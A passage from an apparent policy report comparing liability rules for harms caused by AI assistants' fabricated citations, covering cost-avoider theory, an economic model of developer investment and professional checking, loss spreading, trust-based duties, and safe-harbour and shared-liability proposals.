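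The example also assumes that users check citations whenever doing so saves money. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations on about one answer in ten. At that rate, users in the example would spend $10,000 on checking and still lose $450,000. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), Logue looks for the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, because putting the loss on people achieves little if they won't change their behaviour. Logue thinks consumers are hard to deter because they have cognitive biases and their health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. People may check more when $5,000 is at stake than they did in a low-stakes experiment, but nobody has shown that they check nearly everything.

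Professional users are easier to deter. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that when a registered securities firm breaks the law while using a general AI model, the firm is more likely than the model's provider to be the party that can prevent the violation at the lowest cost. This is consistent with the example of the lawyer, who has a lot at stake and is trained to check references.

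Calabresi's principle can also leave the loss with the person who was harmed. If a patient could have avoided an overdose by calling a pharmacist, the patient might be the cheapest avoider and have to pay the $40,000 hospital bill, even though the developer's system made the mistake. Anyone who thinks liability exists to right wrongs will find that unfair, however low the total cost.

### An economic model of developers and professionals

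In the worked example, the lookup's quality is fixed. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper, let the developer choose how much to spend on accuracy. Their mathematical model concerns a professional who has to choose between a safe course and a risky one, such as a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or go to trial. It has four steps:

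1. The developer decides in private how much to invest in accuracy, and sets a price.
2. The professional decides whether to buy the AI's recommendation. With probability *p* it rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is a hallucination and no better than a coin toss. The recommendation is therefore correct with probability (1 + *p*)/2, or 90% if *p* is 80%.
3. The professional can pay to check the recommendation, but the check catches only some hallucinations.
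4. The professional acts. If the risky course goes wrong, someone else suffers harm, and the professional's reputation suffers whoever has to pay.

If the professional is liable, they make the best use of the AI they have, because they bear the full cost of a mistake. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, since buyers can't see the investment and won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional may follow recommendations too readily because somebody else will pay for the harm. A professional who worries about reputation and expects not to bother checking the recommendations may instead avoid a useful AI altogether.

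Which liability rule is better depends on how accurate the AI already is. Making the professional liable can be better only in a middle range, where the AI is accurate enough to be useful but still needs checking. Above that range, checking is no longer worth the effort, and developer liability is always better because only it leads to further investment. In one of the paper's graphs, the changeover comes when about 65% of recommendations rest on sound information before the developer invests anything, but the graph uses invented figures, so this threshold does not apply to real assistants. The pattern resembles the worked example, in which a good lookup removes the ordinary user's reason to check.

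In the model, training users better may not solve the problem. When professionals become better at catching hallucinations, the developer is less likely to have to pay for one and may invest too little in accuracy.

The model makes the strong assumptions that there is only one developer, that users estimate the AI's accuracy correctly, and that whoever is liable can always pay. The litigant in the fifth test case cannot pay, and many real users misjudge how reliable an assistant is. In the model, liability is also the developer's only reason to improve the AI's accuracy once it has set its price.

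The model's most important assumption is that buyers can't observe accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy were public, making the professional liable would give the ideal result, because buyers would pay more for a better product. A law firm could use published fabrication rates when choosing a tool, but a patient is unlikely to do so. The model therefore supports developer liability more strongly when ordinary people use an assistant than when large firms do.

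The model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* mainly concerns harm to third parties, and a March 2026 version describes the victim as the professional's client. When users bear all the harm themselves, the absence of a liability rule has the same effect as making them liable, which gives them every reason to check and the developer no reason to invest.

### Whoever profits from the risk

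On this view, a business that earns money from an activity bound to hurt some people should pay for the harm as an operating expense, like electricity. Otherwise its owners and customers benefit at the victims' expense. The argument is strongest for victims who gained nothing from the activity, such as the opposing litigant who never used the assistant but spends $30,000 answering the cases it invented.

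The argument that those who profit from an assistant should pay for the harm it causes is weaker when the victim benefited too, and it doesn't single out the developer. A lawyer who drafts a brief in an hour instead of a day profits from the assistant, as does a shop that replaces staff with a chatbot. Profit is also a poor guide to how much each should pay, because a developer may lose money on a free account whose user earns thousands from the answers.

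Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI from liability to encourage its growth, even though open release may make misuse easier. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that people who give something away must still take care, and compares such exemptions to the discredited rule that charities need not pay for the harm they cause. Wu's exemption makes sense if liability should fall on those who profit, but it is hard to defend if the purpose of liability is to prevent harm, because some freely downloadable models invent references far more often than the leading commercial ones.

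### Whoever can spread the loss

A $40,000 hospital bill can bankrupt a patient, while a developer with millions of customers can recover that amount by raising its prices very slightly. In the worked example, the developer could cover the $50,000 of losses that remain after the lookup by adding $5 to the price of each answer. Each user would then pay an extra $5 instead of facing a one in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000.

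Logue proposes a scheme of this kind for physical injuries. Developers and deployers would pay for all injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, whether or not anyone was careless. The scheme is modeled on workers' compensation, in which an agency decides claims and awards benefits on a fixed scale, and injured people give up the right to sue in state courts. A patient who took a harmful dose would not have to prove that the assistant was defective.

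Logue rejects this scheme for financial and legal AI. Even careful financial advice leaves the risk that markets fall, which hurts many people at once, so a developer can't insure against it. For these uses, Logue prefers a high standard of care and strict liability for failures to execute a task. But invented court cases differ from falling markets because one lawyer's false citation usually has no connection with another's, so an insurer could estimate the yearly total. Invented package names are an exception, since a single attacker can reach many users.

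The strongest objection to spreading losses is that customers may pay for the same insurance twice. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer must insure against the same hospital bills, customers pay for that cover in both their premiums and the price of the product. Strict liability would then leave them worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost. The objection is much weaker for the client's $50,000 or the programmer's lost files, because few people have insurance against such losses.

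Spreading the cost among users can also be unfair. If the developer charges everyone the same price, a student who asks for reading suggestions helps pay for law firms' mistakes.

### Whoever invited the trust

The fourth principle depends on why the user believed the answer. Someone who encourages others to rely on a statement should pay if it is false, but a user who trusts it without good reason should not expect compensation.

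Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that developers encourage users to trust their assistants and then disclaim responsibility for that trust. Microsoft advertised its Bing assistant as "like having a research assistant", but a separate notice told users to double-check the facts before acting. Assistants also give fluent, confident answers and rarely indicate how likely those answers are to be correct. The paper calls such output "careless speech", meaning speech that lacks appropriate care for the truth.

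Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found only a few, mostly for particular professions, sectors and public bodies. They therefore propose a new duty for developers to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to bring their models closer to reliable evidence, draw on a range of sources instead of repeating whatever appears most often in the training data, and report publicly on how they do this. The public would take part in decisions about contentious subjects.

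The proposed legal duty to tell the truth would not settle who pays for most fabricated references. Wachter and colleagues worry mainly about subtle errors that gradually damage science, education and public knowledge, and consider obvious hallucinations a smaller risk. Such harm has no single victim who could claim damages. Critics of the duty may fear that officials or companies will decide what is true, and Wachter and colleagues themselves insist that no single body should. The duty would still be easiest to apply to fabricated references, because checking whether a court decided a case does not require judging whether the court was right.

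Basing compensation on trust leaves out the opponent in the fifth test case, who never believed the invented citations. Courts also disagree about when trust is justified. The Hangzhou court thought a user could not rely on an assistant's offer of money, while the Hamm court accepted that customers tend to believe machines.

The principle need not penalise developers for making their assistants more accurate, even though people have better reason to trust an accurate assistant. Suppose a developer cuts harmful fabrications from 100 to 10, and the share of victims who can show that their trust was reasonable rises from 20% to 80%. The developer then pays eight people instead of 20.

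### A shield for users, or ordinary fault

Pearson and Wu both want to limit how far a developer can blame the user, but they would do it in different ways.

Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, a 2026 comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes a "negligence shield" for users whom somebody sues over what an AI model did. A careless user would not be liable. The claimant would have to prove recklessness, meaning that the danger crossed the user's mind and the user ignored it. The shield would not protect users who:

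- have technical expertise in AI
- have already seen the same model cause a similar wrong
- deliberately use a model that is obviously designed to be dangerous.

Pearson argues that liability should pass to the company that put the model on the market, because it understands the system better than its users and can train them to use it. A user who fears liability but can't tell risky requests from safe ones will avoid many harmless uses. A developer can block the risky ones more precisely. Pearson gives fictitious legal cases as an example of an error that is discovered quickly and follows patterns a developer can filter out or flag.

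The shield would suit a tenant who files an invented case without knowing that assistants make up cases, but it suits lawyers badly. A lawyer with no technical training and no earlier incident might fall outside all three exceptions, and could then use the shield against the client who lost $50,000. Pearson supports the idea with *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a judge declined to punish a lawyer for filing cases that Google's Bard had invented. But the judge had to find bad faith before imposing that kind of sanction, and the ruling did not decide whether a client could recover damages for carelessness.

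Pearson's proposal would also make it easy for companies to avoid liability. A developer might shift the loss back to users by requiring them to watch a five-minute tutorial, which could give them enough knowledge to lose the proposal's protection. The proposal would also do little for the patient, because it protects users from other people's claims but does not create a claim for users who are themselves hurt.

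Wu would keep fault as the general rule for everyone. In Wu's view, an activity's danger does not justify strict liability. A fault rule lets a court examine what each party did and can handle many kinds of loss. To help claimants, Wu would combine transparency duties with rules that make defendants disclose evidence, but would not extend presumptions of fault very far. A developer could not automatically escape or reduce its liability by pointing to the user's carelessness, even if the user's act directly caused the harm.

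IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that China's Supreme People's Court similarly made ordinary fault liability the default for harm caused by AI, partly to avoid burdening a young industry. The court's opinions guide judges but do not create new law.

Wu's approach depends on effective disclosure. Access to internal test results would help claimants who, like Mark Walters, lack evidence of carelessness, but many still could not afford an expert to interpret the results.

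### Innovation, access to legal help and careless users

Opponents of developer liability often argue that it will hold back useful products. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* adds that large companies can afford the testing, lawyers and insurance that such rules require, while start-ups generally cannot. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, warns that even a negligence rule can deter good designs, because juries may side with an injured person and call the best possible design unreasonable. Pearson, however, expects competition and the prospect of large profits to keep companies building models.

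The burden on the developer depends on how often a fabrication leads to a loss. In the worked example, strict liability costs the developer $5 an answer after the lookup, or $1,000 a month for someone who asks 200 questions, which is far more than a $20 subscription could cover. But the example assumes that every fabricated reference causes a $5,000 loss. If a better model invents a reference in one answer in 5,000, and one in 50 of those leads to a $5,000 loss, the cost is two cents an answer, or $4 a month for the same user. At that rate, the developer would do better to use the lookup only for subjects such as law and medicine, where more is at stake.

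Access to legal help is a more serious concern, because a developer that fears liability can refuse to answer legal questions. Developers are less likely to refuse if they are liable only for references they failed to look up, because they can avoid liability by looking up the references and still answer. Concern for access is also a reason to protect users, since people who can't afford a lawyer can't afford to pay an opponent $30,000 either.

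If developers always paid, users might stop checking references. In the Barcelona model this can happen, but concern for reputation limits it. A lawyer who could pass the whole financial loss to a developer would still risk suspension, and a patient would still want to avoid an overdose even if a company covered the hospital bill. The danger is greatest for businesses that suffer only financial losses and use an assistant thousands of times. A court can deal with this by reducing a careless user's award without excusing the developer altogether.

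### Comparing the liability rules

In the worked example, each of the main rules gives the developer a reason to install the lookup, because it costs $500 and prevents $450,000 of losses. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $50,000 and in whether a lawyer with $100,000 at stake still has a financial reason to check.

| Rule | Who bears the remaining $50,000 | Does it pay the lawyer to check? |
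|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Users | Yes |
| Strict liability, whatever the user did | Developer | No |
| Strict liability, with less for careless users | Mostly the developer | Usually |
| Safe harbour for a developer that verifies citations | Users | Yes |
| Equal shares | Half each | Yes |

Negligence works well when a court knows which precautions exist. Suppose a better lookup would cost another $3 an answer but save $5 an answer by catching the last ten fabrications. Under a negligence rule, a developer might leave it out and hope that no claimant learned of it. Under strict liability, the developer would install it to save money. But if strict liability ignored the user's conduct, lawyers with $100,000 at stake could skip $100,000 of checking while the developer paid for $1 million of losses.

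Soyer and Tettenborn, in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, support strict liability for death and injury and a special fault-based rule for harm to dignity or reputation. The British Columbia Law Institute would adapt existing law, and in *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* it rejects strict liability as the sole solution. Hiller and Sewell, in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a middle course in which courts would presume that certain AI systems had malfunctioned unless the defendant proved otherwise.

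A **safe harbour** would protect a party from liability if it had taken a specified precaution. For example, a developer might not be liable for an invented court case if it had looked up every citation in an approved database and clearly flagged those it could not find. This would avoid disputes about what counts as reasonable care, and a small company would know what it had to do. But developers would have little reason to do better than the approved method, so a regulator would have to keep raising the standard. The protection should cover only the reference, not the advice it supports, such as a drug dose.

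A safe harbour could protect the user instead. De Chiara and colleagues analyse a rule under which the professional is liable unless they checked the AI's recommendation, in which case the developer pays. The rule gives both sides a reason to take care, and making the professional liable regardless would be better in only a few situations. It can be hard to apply because a court must be able to verify that the professional checked, and sometimes what the check revealed. Citation lookups can avoid part of this difficulty, since a database can record each search and its result. In low-risk work, professionals may also check only to shift liability. That becomes more likely as the check gets worse at catching errors, because a poor check seldom uncovers a problem that would leave them liable.

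Under **shared liability**, the developer and the user each bear part of the loss. Even a small share could affect what the developer does. In the worked example, a developer that bore 1% of the losses would save $4,500 by spending $500 on the lookup. But bearing even half the losses would not be enough to make it buy the better lookup, which would save it only $2.50 an answer for an extra $3.

If losses were split equally, users would have a financial reason to check only once $20,000 was at stake, although checking is worthwhile for society from $10,000. De Chiara and colleagues also find a trade-off, in which a larger share for the professional improves checking and a larger share for the developer improves accuracy. A fixed split would be simpler than asking a jury to assign percentages of fault, but it would treat a patient and a law firm alike. An equal split would leave the patient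 with $20,000 of the hospital bill, so legislators who chose fixed shares would have good reason to set a smaller one for consumers than for professionals.
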